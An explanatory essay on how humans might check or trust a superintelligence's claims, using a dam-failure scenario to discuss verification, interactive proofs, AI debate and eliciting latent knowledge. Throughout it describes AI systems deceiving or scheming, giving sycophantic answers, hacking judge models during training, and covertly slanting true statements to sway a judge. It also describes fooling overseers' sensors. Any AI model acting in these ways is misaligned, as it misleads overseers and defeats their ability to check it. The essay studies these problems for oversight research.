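# Can humans learn what they need to know from a superintelligence whose reasoning they cannot follow?

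## What it means to act on a claim one cannot follow

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms the best humans by a wide margin in nearly every intellectual task. Such a system could arrive at true and useful claims for reasons that no person can follow, and people would have to decide what to do about them. Machine-learning researchers study part of this problem as scalable oversight, which the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes as the problem of how humans can reliably supervise a model more capable than themselves. Philosophers who study testimony work on an older version of the problem. They ask what a person gains by taking another's word for something, and what that person still lacks.

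Suppose an AI system that monitors a large earth dam reports that the dam will fail unless the operator lowers the reservoir. Engineers go through its reasoning but cannot follow why the dam should fail, because page after page refers to quantities that correspond to nothing in soil mechanics. Lowering the reservoir would deprive the valley of a season of irrigation water, but if the warning is right, leaving it full would flood the town below.

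An engineer would have *native understanding* of the warning if she could follow the reasoning in the system's own concepts and steps, but nobody at the dam can. *Translated understanding* means grasping the reasoning, or only its conclusion, through a version in human concepts that usually leaves something out. For example, the system might say that water seeping through the foundation is carrying away fine soil, so that a channel is growing under the dam. Engineers know that mechanism well, but they cannot tell from this explanation whether the system's calculation found such a channel or something they have no word for, which "channel" only approximates.

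People can sometimes translate a machine's reasoning into terms they understand. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) recounts that nine mathematicians published a companion paper the same day that verified the argument and put it into human mathematical language, and that they had to discuss, simplify and improve it before their field could absorb it. They succeeded because they could follow the machine's argument once they worked at it, whereas the engineers at the dam have tried to follow their machine's argument and failed.

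*Verification* means testing whether a claim is true without having to come up with it oneself or trust whoever made it. The engineers could drill a borehole where the channel should be, or put dye in the reservoir and watch for it in the springs downstream. Finding the channel would confirm that part of the warning, whether or not anyone trusted the system. Finding nothing would be weaker evidence, since the borehole may have missed. Leaving the reservoir full and waiting would settle the whole question, but the risk is unacceptable.

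A *decision-relevant truth* is a fact that would change which action a person should take. For a dam operator, one example is that the dam will fail at its present water level. The mineral content of the foundation probably wouldn't change what she should do. A decision may well depend on several such truths. The wet upstream face of an earth dam can slump if the water in front of it drops too quickly, so correct advice to lower the reservoir could still be inadequate if it doesn't tell the operator how fast to lower it.

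### How much the operator has to understand

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, begin with a case similar to the dam, in which an oracle answers every question correctly but gives no reasons. They think people should use its answers, but they argue that a world that relied on the oracle would lose understanding. They divide understanding into comprehension (people can explain a claim, its assumptions and its limits), critical assessment (they can challenge the claim and reject it if necessary) and capability retention (they can keep doing the work without depending wholly on one AI system). The oracle is correct by stipulation, but the dam operator has no such assurance, so she needs critical assessment tonight. Capability retention will matter later, when the next dam needs an engineer.

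The same paper distinguishes a verified finding, which someone has confirmed by methods the field accepts, from an understood finding, which people can also explain, defend and contest. Doctors have long acted on verified findings that nobody fully understood. They used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of its mechanism, and they still prescribe lithium without one. But doctors can try a drug on many patients and count the results, and no such count is possible for this dam, which will fail once or not at all.

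A person can also understand a decision fairly well without understanding the reasoning behind one of its inputs. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) say that someone deciding whether to deploy an AI system should understand the decision, how it is framed, the system in its surroundings, and the justification for thinking it safe. They propose testing whether the person can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, and they want her to write down what she does not understand and whether it matters. From the philosopher Catherine Elgin they take the idea of a "felicitous falsehood", a simplification that is true enough for the purpose at hand. The seepage story might be one, if it is wrong in its details but leads the operator to open the same gates at the same speed as the true explanation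 would. Barrett and colleagues have applied their method to a fictional robotics company but have not yet tested a real decision-maker, so there is little evidence so far on whether people can show the understanding it asks for.

Someone might object that none of this is new, since the mayor of the town below the dam already acts on ordinary engineers' reports that he cannot follow. Heidari and Mohseni reply that in the mayor's case some member of the community still understands the report, and others can question that person and hold them to account. If no engineer can follow the system, no such person exists. Heidari and Mohseni seem right about what has changed, but their reply doesn't yet show that the operator should ignore the warning.

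### The answer, the argument and the source

The operator could try to assess the answer (does the dam fail?), the argument (do the stated reasons support that conclusion?) or the source (does this system get such matters right, and does it report them honestly?). One of these can be good when another is bad, but with a good human expert all three are usually good, and it is easy to treat a judgment of one as a judgment of another.

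A system could conclude, by valid reasoning from a stuck pressure gauge, that a dam will fail when the dam is fine. Park makes the general point that a valid proof can still rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question. An operator who asks whether the dam will hold in normal operation may get a correct "yes" and then lose the dam in a flood, which the question did not cover.

An argument can also be correct except for one step. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school arithmetic, rewarding them when another model, acting as judge, accepted their solutions. In a problem about how many pictures three children drew in total, one solution correctly found that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but gave the sum as 31 instead of 41. A judge about five times the size of the trained model accepted the answer. Anyone can redo that sum, but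 a similar mistake could be anywhere in the pages that the engineers cannot follow.

A system can also give a right answer with a worthless argument. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that when developers reward only checkable final answers, they encourage models to guess and to fabricate reasoning. Perhaps the system has learned that old earth dams tend to fail after wet springs, and the seepage it describes played no part in its prediction. The warning may still be correct. In that case the operator saves the town by lowering the reservoir, but then sends a crew to fill a channel that does not exist.

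A source that is right 99 times in 100 is still wrong once, and nobody can tell from its record which answer is wrong. A dishonest source can still give a valid proof. Nobody had to trust OpenAI about the Erdős conjecture, because mathematicians could check the argument themselves. Checking the argument can replace trusting the source, and checking the answer directly can replace both. At the dam, nobody can follow the argument and the boreholes test the answer only in part, so acting on the claim depends a good deal on trusting the source.

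### Honest error, pleasing answers and deception

A false warning could reach the operator by *honest error*: the system's own best reckoning is wrong, and it reports that reckoning. It could be *an answer shaped to please*, one that the system gives because answers like it have won approval. Or it could be *deliberate deception*, in which the system has reached a different conclusion and reports a false one because an empty reservoir serves some aim of its own. In an honest error the report and the system's internal conclusion agree. In a deception they do not. With a pleasing answer it is harder to say, since the system may never have worked out a better answer than the one that its judge would like. (The *judge* is whichever human or weaker model must decide whether to accept the claim.)

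In a 2021 post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, Ajeya Cotra compared the judge to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Some applicants are Saints, who want to help. Others are Sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short run or satisfies the letter of the instructions, or Schemers, who want the company for their own purposes. The child can ask each applicant to explain a strategy but cannot tell which strategy is best. The child can also watch each applicant work for a trial period, but Sycophants and Schemers will both make the trial go well. Cotra argues that people who train AI systems are mostly in the child's position because they judge the systems by outward behaviour.

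Ordinary training can lead a model to give pleasing answers, even if it has no hidden motive. Developers commonly have human raters compare pairs of answers, fit a second model to predict the raters' preferences, and then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. According to *The Polite Liar* (2025), raters often prefer a confident and slightly wrong answer to a hedged and accurate one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* adds that when the model is more capable than its raters, they may mark down correct answers they cannot fully understand and mark up wrong ones that look convincing. In such training, a neat story about seepage would score better than a true warning with an unintelligible reason, even if there were no seepage.

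Honest errors should become rarer as systems improve, and nothing makes them especially likely where the judge can't detect them. But training reinforces whatever answers the judge accepts, including wrong ones, and a more capable model can find more of the judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is training in which another AI model supplies the approval in place of human raters.) They trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems and rewarded it with the share of eight votes it won from a smaller judge model, which stayed fixed throughout. The trained model started slightly worse than the judge at these problems but soon became better. The researchers measured accuracy against reference answers that neither training nor the judge used. As training continued, the model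 won more votes, but its accuracy peaked and then declined, and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. The decline was faster with an even weaker judge.

Wang's arithmetic experiments suggest that the gap between model and judge may not fully explain why judges are fooled. Across 12 pairings, judges that were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones tended to end up more deeply fooled. In two comparisons specified in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled sooner, the opposite of what the gap would predict. One judge with a billion parameters went from accepting 62 percent of its model's answers to accepting 100 percent, while the accuracy of those answers fell from 33 to 2 percent. Wang concedes that 12 pairings are too few to formally separate the two explanations. All but one of the judges were also at least as large as the models they judged, so the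 experiments barely test the case of a judge far below its model. Neither explanation should reassure the dam operator much, because the gap between her and a superintelligence is enormous, and people are least able to judge answers to the questions for which they would want one.

The evidence on deliberate deception is thinner. The position paper *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that systems trained like today's most capable models could learn to act deceptively because deception earns higher reward. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) reports that the tendency to fake answers appeared to grow with size among four reasoning models from one family, though four models are too few to establish a trend. It found no evidence that preference training or reasoning by itself made models fake more. The argument for expecting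 deception to get worse rests mainly on how deception works. In Cotra's account, a Schemer behaves during training just as a Saint would, so a judge learns little from good behaviour under test, and a more capable Schemer is better placed to recognise a test. If people catch a lie and penalise it, the model may become honest or may become better at hiding its lies. Cotra notes that optimists expect a model rewarded for honesty where people can check its answers to stay honest where they cannot. Pessimists doubt this, and the dam case depends on which group is right.

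### Where opinions divide

In autumn 2026, AI systems produced mathematical proofs that computers accepted but experts could not follow. One was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reported that the proof has roughly 17 million lines of code, too much for any human to digest. Checking programs accepted it within a day, but the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

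Some people hold that checking the answer is enough, without following how the system reached it. Others think researchers can get the system's knowledge translated into human terms faithfully enough for people to judge and use it. Another view is that people can rely on a system's tested record, as they rely on instruments they could not build. Sceptics answer that none of these is enough, because people cannot check the answers where the stakes are highest, translations may be made to please them, and a system can build a good record by behaving well while people are watching.

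They disagree on five questions. Does a machine-checked proof establish what a decision depends on, or only a formal statement that may not capture it? Can a weaker judge tell sound arguments from unsound ones when a stronger system has written both? Can researchers extract the information in a model when they cannot trust its output? How much of a superhuman discovery can people understand, given time and help? And which decisions can people safely make with partial understanding, when the operator must decide whether to open the gates before anyone understands the rest?

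## The case that checking the answer is enough

The dam operator wants to know whether the dam will fail. She cares how the system reached its conclusion only because she cannot test the conclusion directly. If she could, she would not need to read the pages of reasoning that no engineer can follow.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, defended a general form of this idea in 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, had argued that humans could not verify the plans they would most want from an advanced AI. Christiano replied that this claim does not fit experience in research and development, where checking work is much easier than producing it in nearly every field. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with it. Confirming that quantum mechanics explains the known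 experiments is far easier than inventing the theory, and a buyer can test a graphics chip by running programs on it.

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, applied the same principle to research on AI safety. If people can evaluate this research more easily than they can do it, they can let AI systems do the research and spend their own time evaluating it.

Critics answered that these examples mostly involve people who are trying to do good work, and that a liar's work is harder to check. Christiano granted that someone could design a chip that only looks useful, but he thought this would be much harder than designing a useful one. He also thought recognising a good argument against the fake chip would be easier than designing the fake. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes the whole pattern because he thinks the hard part in most fields is knowing which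 questions to ask.

Even if Christiano is right that checking a claim is easier than finding it, checking could be a thousand times easier and still be beyond any human if finding the claim took a superintelligence. The case therefore needs ways of checking that stay easy however hard the answer was to find, and computer scientists have found several.

### Problems with answers that are easy to check

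Most people would need a while with pencil and paper to find two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8,051, but they could check in a minute that 83 × 97 works. The pair of factors is a *certificate*, which is extra information that comes with an answer and lets a weaker party check it with little effort.

A problem belongs to the class P if some program can solve every case of it quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check quickly. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives jigsaws and Sudoku as everyday comparisons. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a program can check an answer by solving the problem again. If P is not equal to NP, some problems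 in NP have answers that a program can check quickly but that no program can find quickly in every case. Most researchers suspect that P is not equal to NP, according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), but nobody has proved it. Problems sometimes turn out to be easier than they looked. Testing whether a number is prime had been known to be in NP since the 1970s, and in 2002 three computer scientists in Kanpur showed that it is also in P.

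The standard example of a problem in NP is satisfiability. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, describe it as a row of on/off switches and a list of rules. One rule might be that if switch 2 is on, switch 1 or switch 3 must be on too. The question is whether any setting obeys every rule. A hundred switches have about 10³⁰ settings, far too many to try, but someone given a setting that works can confirm it by checking each rule. Satisfiability is also among the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a fast program for it would give a fast program for every other problem in NP.

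Some of the dam operator's questions have this form. She might ask whether any schedule of gate openings would empty the reservoir by Friday without flooding the town or letting the upstream face slump. If the system answers "yes", it can give the engineers a schedule, and they can run it through their own model hour by hour without needing to know how the system found it. If the system answers "no", it is claiming that every possible schedule fails, and there may be no short certificate for that.

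### The claim that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false

P ≠ NP would mean that some problems in NP have no fast program, but it leaves open how slow the best program must be. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerns satisfiability with at most three switches in each rule. Under ETH, for some fixed fraction δ, every program needs about 2^(δn) steps on the worst cases with n switches. Many other results about the difficulty of problems rely on ETH.

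On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the claimed running time as 2 to the power C·n·(log log n)/√(log n), for some constant C. The factor that multiplies n eventually falls below any fixed δ as n grows, but it shrinks extremely slowly. OpenAI's preprint gives no value for C. Dias and Lima calculated that with C = 3 the bound would beat trying every setting only beyond about 10¹²⁶ switches, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. They also traced the constants through the proof of the preprint's sharper bound, which covers puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch, and found that it guarantees no saving until the total number of switches and rules, written in binary, has more than a billion digits. The algorithm could do better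 than its proof guarantees, but so far the result is about how running times grow and gives nobody a faster way to solve a real puzzle.

If the disproof stands, theorists will have to restate hundreds of results. Brunner and colleagues show that many of them survive almost intact on a weaker assumption, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It holds that satisfiability with an input of length L cannot be solved in 2^(L^c) steps for any c below 1. For puzzles whose diagram of switches and rules can be drawn flat without crossing lines, ETH had ruled out any running time whose exponent grows more slowly than √n. The older assumption still rules out exponents of n^0.49 and n^0.499, but theorists can't use it to separate results that differ only by a logarithm in the exponent.

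P versus NP remains open, because the new algorithm's running time still grows far faster than any fixed power of n. In AFP's *L'hypothèse de leur vie renversée par une IA*, Impagliazzo says that the result does not threaten computer security, though later work building on it might force people to strengthen their encryption.

OpenAI reported that its model found the disproof of ETH on 16 October and that it checked the proof the next day in Lean, a programming language whose small core program checks every step of a mathematical proof. The Lean version establishes a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, but this bound would still refute ETH. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, are helping to organise an independent review. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice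 que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that they have asked OpenAI for all the raw data and warned that their participation does not certify the result. Dias and Lima wrote while the review was under way and accepted the proofs without assessing them. Brunner and colleagues, writing in November, already treat ETH as false.

None of this weakens the case for checking, even if the reviewers confirm the result. The case depends on certificates being easy to check, and a faster way to find solutions doesn't make them harder to check. If somebody proved that P equals NP and gave a practical algorithm, the operator could still check a gate schedule, and she would have less need of a superintelligence to find one.

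In AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo said he would have much preferred the discovery to come from a human who could explain their thought process. The review may establish that his hypothesis is false without providing such an explanation. Someone who defends checking can agree that this is a loss, but add that it is no reason to keep believing the hypothesis.

### Freivalds' test

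A certificate lets the checker avoid the search, but she still has to go through the whole certificate. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rusiņš Freivalds found a way to check one kind of calculation with much less work than repeating it.

Suppose an untrusted machine multiplies two tables of numbers, or matrices. A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the machine returns a table C with 51 in place of 50. The checker picks a column r of random 0s and 1s. She multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C multiplied by r. If C really is the product of A and B, the two always agree. With a column of two entries there are four possible choices:

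| Random r | A times (B times r) | C times r | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error exposed |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error exposed |

Two of the four choices expose the error, and for a false product of any size, at least half of the choices do. Suppose C is wrong in row i, column j, and every entry of r is fixed except the jth. Changing the jth entry from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results in row i by exactly the size of the error. The gap therefore can't be zero both times, so at least one of the two choices exposes the error.

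A false product has at most a one in two chance of passing one round of the test, and less than a one in a million chance of passing 20 independent rounds. Multiplying two tables with a thousand rows and columns each takes a billion multiplications by the schoolbook method, while 20 rounds of the test take roughly 60 million small operations.

The guarantee is the same whether the error in C is an honest mistake or a superintelligence's lie, provided that the machine commits to C before the checker draws her random numbers and can't predict them. If it could predict that she would use only (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of C without being caught.

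### Questioning an untrusted prover

Freivalds' checker receives one answer and then works alone. In an *interactive proof*, which computer scientists introduced in the 1980s, a weak *verifier* can keep questioning a powerful *prover* that she doesn't trust. Her running time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, and she may use random numbers. A problem has an interactive proof if an honest prover can convince her of a true claim with high probability, and no prover, however powerful, can convince her of a false claim except with low probability.

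A small puzzle from Dias and Lima illustrates how this works, though they use it for another purpose. There are three switches and two rules: "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. With 300 switches, nobody could count the settings that obey the rules by hand, so suppose the verifier wants to check a prover's count without counting them.

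She first turns the rules into arithmetic. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be 1 for a switch that is on and 0 for one that is off. The expression 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is 1 if a setting obeys the first rule and 0 if it doesn't, and the second rule has a similar expression. Call the product of the two expressions F. Adding up F over all eight settings gives 5. But F also has a value when x₁ is 7, even though no switch can be set to 7, and the verifier uses this.

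The verifier asks the prover for the total over all settings of switches 2 and 3, with x₁ left as an unknown. The correct answer is x₁ + 2. She checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 2 and 3, add up to the claimed 5. Then she draws a random number for x₁, say 7, and the formula gives 9. The prover must now defend a smaller claim, that the total over switches 2 and 3 is 9 when x₁ is 7. They deal with x₂ and x₃ in the same way. Once every unknown has a number, the verifier computes F once and compares the result with the prover's last claim.

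If the prover instead claims that there are six good settings, the true formula's values at 0 and 1 don't add up to 6, so the prover has to send a false formula whose values do, perhaps 2x₁ + 2. Two different straight lines cross at one point at most, and these cross at 0. When the verifier draws 7, the false formula gives 16 and the true one gives 9, so the prover has another false claim to defend. The verifier misses the lie only if one of her random numbers is a point where the false and true formulas cross. If she draws from the numbers 0 to 100 and does her arithmetic with remainders after division by 101, the chance of that is at most 4 in 101. She can make it as small as she likes by replacing 101 with a larger prime number. For 300 switches, she would need 300 rounds of questions instead of having to check 2³⁰⁰ settings.

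In 1989, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found this method of checking a count. Adi Shamir soon extended it to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it runs. The resulting theorem, IP = PSPACE, is that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly the problems in PSPACE. These include all of NP and probably much more, such as working out which player can force a win in suitably defined board games. Interactive proofs can also establish the "no" answers that lack short certificates. If a system tells the dam operator that no safe gate schedule exists, it is claiming that the number of safe schedules is zero, which a verifier can check by the same questioning.

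This is the best mathematical support for the view that checking is enough. The verifier doesn't need to trust the prover or follow how it found the answer, and extra intelligence doesn't help a lying prover. But somebody first has to write the whole question as arithmetic, and nobody knows how to do that for most questions about a dam.

### Debate

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a method for questions that people can't write as arithmetic. In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, and each is rewarded for winning. The three proved that if both debaters play as well as possible, a judge who can only do quick checks can reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE. A judge who checks a certificate from a single system can do this only for questions in NP.

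Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) set out the logic behind this in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. A certificate shows that the system can produce something the judge will accept. In a debate, the side with the right answer has an opening claim that lets it respond to any reply from the opponent, then to any reply to that response, and so on until the judge can decide. Problems in PSPACE have the same structure of alternating moves.

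In a debate about the dam, the operator could ask whether her engineers' seepage model, run forward for a week from today's readings, ends with a channel through the foundation. One system answers yes, and its opponent answers no. The model advances one second at a time, so a week is 604,800 steps, and nobody will check them all. Instead, the first system states what the model shows halfway through the week. If the opponent rejects that statement, they argue about the first half, and if it accepts, they argue about the second. After 20 such halvings, they disagree about a single second.

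Within that second they narrow the dispute to one patch of soil. The first system puts the flow through it at 2 litres a second, and the opponent puts it at 0.2. In the model, flow is permeability times pressure gradient times area. The debaters agree on 0.0001 metres a second for the permeability, 0.5 for the gradient and 4 square metres for the area. The operator multiplies these and gets 0.0002 cubic metres a second, or 0.2 litres, so the first system has lost. She has checked one multiplication out of many millions and learned that the model does not predict a channel. If the opponent's number had been wrong, the same procedure would have shown that.

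Halving also explains why the theorem covers such long computations. A hundred rounds can narrow a computation of about 10³⁰ steps to a single step, as long as the debaters can describe the computation's state at any moment briefly enough for the judge to handle. This is why the theorem limits the memory a computation can use but not the time it can take.

Under the 2018 theorem, an honest debater may need enormous computing power to find the right moves. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this in 2023 with *doubly-efficient debate*, in which honest debaters need only a reasonable amount of computation and the judge needs very little. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a version for computations that use human judgments or sensor readings, which can vary when repeated. One system works through the computation bit by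 bit, stating the probability that each next bit will be a 1. The two systems jointly choose the random number that determines the bit, so that neither can control the result. The opponent may stop at any point to challenge a stated probability, and the judge then tests only that one. If the original claim is true, an honest system can win at least two times in three, whatever its opponent does.

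"Very little" here means little compared with the length of the computation. Holland and colleagues give a formula for how many samples the judge needs to settle a challenge. The number depends on how strongly small errors in single steps can affect the final answer. If an error in one step changes the answer by the same amount, the judge needs at least about 20 million samples. A computer could manage that, but the dam operator couldn't give 20 million opinions by tonight. As with the new satisfiability algorithm, a theorem about growth can be true but useless in a particular case because its constants are too large. Better proofs might reduce them.

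### What the theorems assume

All these results start from a precisely stated question. The operator's debate settled only what the engineers' model predicts, not whether the model describes her dam or whether the agreed permeability is right for soil nobody has sampled. Freivalds' test would pass a correct multiplication even if the numbers came from a broken gauge. Formal proof has the same weakness, since a checking program can confirm only the statement somebody wrote down.

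Even when a debate reaches the correct verdict on a precise question, a debater could use it to influence the judge on other matters. Holland and colleagues show mathematically that a debater can pass the judge information about another matter by slanting its statements so slightly that its chance of winning hardly changes. The amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. For example, a system could win an honest debate about seepage while choosing true details that convince the operator she should replace the chief engineer. The researchers propose having the opponent check for small slants that persist over many rounds, which would limit this but not rule it out.

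The debate theorem also assumes optimal play, and in this respect it gives weaker protection than an interactive proof. The verifier's random questions catch a liar in an interactive proof, but in a debate the other debater has to do it. The judge may accept a false claim if the opponent can't find the flaw, which can happen when a dishonest system makes its argument tangled enough. Lechner and colleagues add that training may never find a winning strategy, even if one exists. In their mathematical model, the debaters must use the judge's verdicts to learn how she decides. They construct cases in which opposed debaters never learn to give right answers, although cooperating ones would learn after a fixed number of mistakes.

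Lechner and colleagues also question whether the theorems describe the right kind of superiority. The theorems treat the AI system as a faster computer than the judge, but they think a superhuman system is more likely to be ahead because it has learned facts about the world that people haven't. Their example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. It seems to solve problems that are extremely hard in general, probably because it has learned which cases occur in nature. If the dam warning rests on a pattern the system learned from the records of thousands of other dams, the debaters may have no long calculation to halve.

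Finally, the judge has to be reliable on the last step, which is small by design in Christiano's argument. Experts still miss small things. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. The judge's errors can also multiply when systems learn from her verdicts. Lechner and colleagues prove that for any whole number d above 1, there are problems on which a learner makes at most d mistakes if the judge is always right, but k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to d times k.

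The dam operator can reliably multiply three numbers, and her engineers know how to measure these three: a permeability, a gradient and an area. If the debate had ended in a disagreement over the value of one of the system's own quantities, which have no equivalent in soil mechanics, she would have had nothing to check it against.

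## The case that the system's knowledge can be translated into human terms

The dam operator cannot check a quantity that exists only in the system's calculation, but she may not have to. She wants to know about things she has words for, such as whether soil is washing out of the foundation and whether the town will be under water on Friday. If the system has worked out the answers in its own terms, perhaps researchers can train it to report them honestly in words she understands.

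*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes what makes this difficult. A model's *latent knowledge* is information it uses to make predictions but doesn't show in its output. *Elicitation* means getting a model to report what it knows rather than what its questioner would believe or like to hear.

### The guarded diamond

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that holds a diamond. The vault has a camera and many moving parts, and only an AI system can operate the parts well enough to stop a skilled robber. The core of the system is a *predictor*, which takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate best.

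Most of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. The footage will show a diamond on its pedestal whether the system has protected the diamond, a robber has swapped it for a fake, or someone has made the camera replay an old recording. Because the system searches for whatever looks best, it may well find a plan that makes the camera replay a recording. A system that managed a dam by its pressure gauges could go wrong in the same way. One sequence of gate and pump settings might lower the readings by reducing the water pressure inside the dam, and another might lower them by clogging the gauges with silt.

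The owner could install more cameras or send a guard to look. Christiano and colleagues think extra sensors are sensible, but a capable enough system could also forge the guard's report. They would rather not rely on adding sensors faster than the AI finds ways around them.

However, the predictor correctly predicted that the camera would keep showing a diamond after a break-in. It could only do so if its calculation included the break-in, and in that sense it knows about the break-in. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" therefore proposes adding a *reporter*, an extra part of the model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. If the reporter truthfully answers that the diamond is gone, the owner can reject the plan without learning how the theft would work.

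### Two reporters with the same score

To train the reporter, people need questions whose answers they know. The obvious approach is to let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens, and reward the reporter for matching their answers. They would then hope that the reporter keeps answering truthfully when the AI's plans become too complicated for them to follow.

Christiano and colleagues test this hope on a simple case in which the predictor and the people both reason with a *Bayes net*, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which, and how strongly. The two diagrams can have different variables. The predictor's might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person's might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "abroad".

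A *direct translator* is a reporter that works out the person's variable from the predictor's variables. It finds the points where the predictor has a diamond and checks whether they lie inside the vault. A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor, and works out what a person would conclude from them. The two give the same answer whenever people can tell what happened:

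| What happens | What the camera shows | People's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Present | Present | Present |
| A robber takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A robber takes it behind a badly hung photograph | The diamond, with the photograph's edge visible | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A robber takes it behind a perfect recording | The diamond | Unreliable | Gone | Present |

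Training can use only the cases where people's answers are reliable, and in those cases the truthful reporter and the human simulator both score perfectly. If a labeller makes one mistake, the human simulator copies it and scores higher than the truthful reporter.

People could try to collect answers to harder questions from someone who plans a break-in, because the planner knows what happened even when onlookers can't tell. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could find, and the planner exploits flaw 9. An onlooker who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 will see nothing wrong, so the planner's answers would expose a reporter that imitates this onlooker. They would not expose a reporter that imitates an onlooker who checks all 100 flaws, and that reporter would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

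AI assistants could teach people more about transistors, perhaps through debate. But Christiano and colleagues argue that even if debate and similar methods worked perfectly, people might still know less than a predictor. Training might put knowledge into the predictor much more efficiently than any process of research and explanation could teach that knowledge to people. A reporter that imitated the best-informed human would then miss whatever only the predictor had learned.

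Dam engineers are better placed to train a reporter than the diamond's owner, at least if their system only gives warnings and doesn't control the gauges. They could train it on old dams that crews later drained and dug up, using what the crews found as the correct answers. This training would penalise a reporter that only predicted what engineers conclude from gauges, but not one that predicted what the crews would conclude. Crews are rarely wrong about whether there is a hole, though, so the second kind of reporter would mislead the operator mainly about kinds of failure that a crew wouldn't recognise after digging.

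### Why the human simulator may be easier to learn

When two reporters score equally well, which one training finds depends on other things, such as which is simpler. The direct translator only has to translate between two sets of variables, while the human simulator has to model how people think. Translation seems simpler at first, but it may have to become more complex as the predictor grows, whereas the model of how people think does not.

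Christiano and colleagues show this with John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. Suppose the predictor tracks every cell, but people see only the number of live cells in each block of a thousand by a thousand. They have learned to describe what they see in terms of objects, such as one that adds 5 to the count and drifts diagonally, or one that adds 13 and moves in a straight line twice as fast. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells behind each kind of object, while a human simulator stores only the objects' sizes and behaviour. If each object had a billion cells, the patterns would take up vastly more room, but the list of behaviours would grow much more slowly.

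Penalising a reporter's complexity can fail, because the penalty favours the direct translator when the dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones is short, but the human simulator when it is long. For example, a reporter that had to count the people in a room from a predictor's description of physical fields might need to work out the atoms, then the molecules, then the solid objects before it could identify people.

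Penalising computation time looks more promising. The human simulator must reason from the footage to an answer for every question, while the direct translator can look up results that the predictor has already computed. But lookups may be slow if the predictor has ten trillion variables, and the training questions may require only quick human reasoning. Harder questions would slow the human simulator down, though neither reporter could answer some of them, such as what an encrypted message says.

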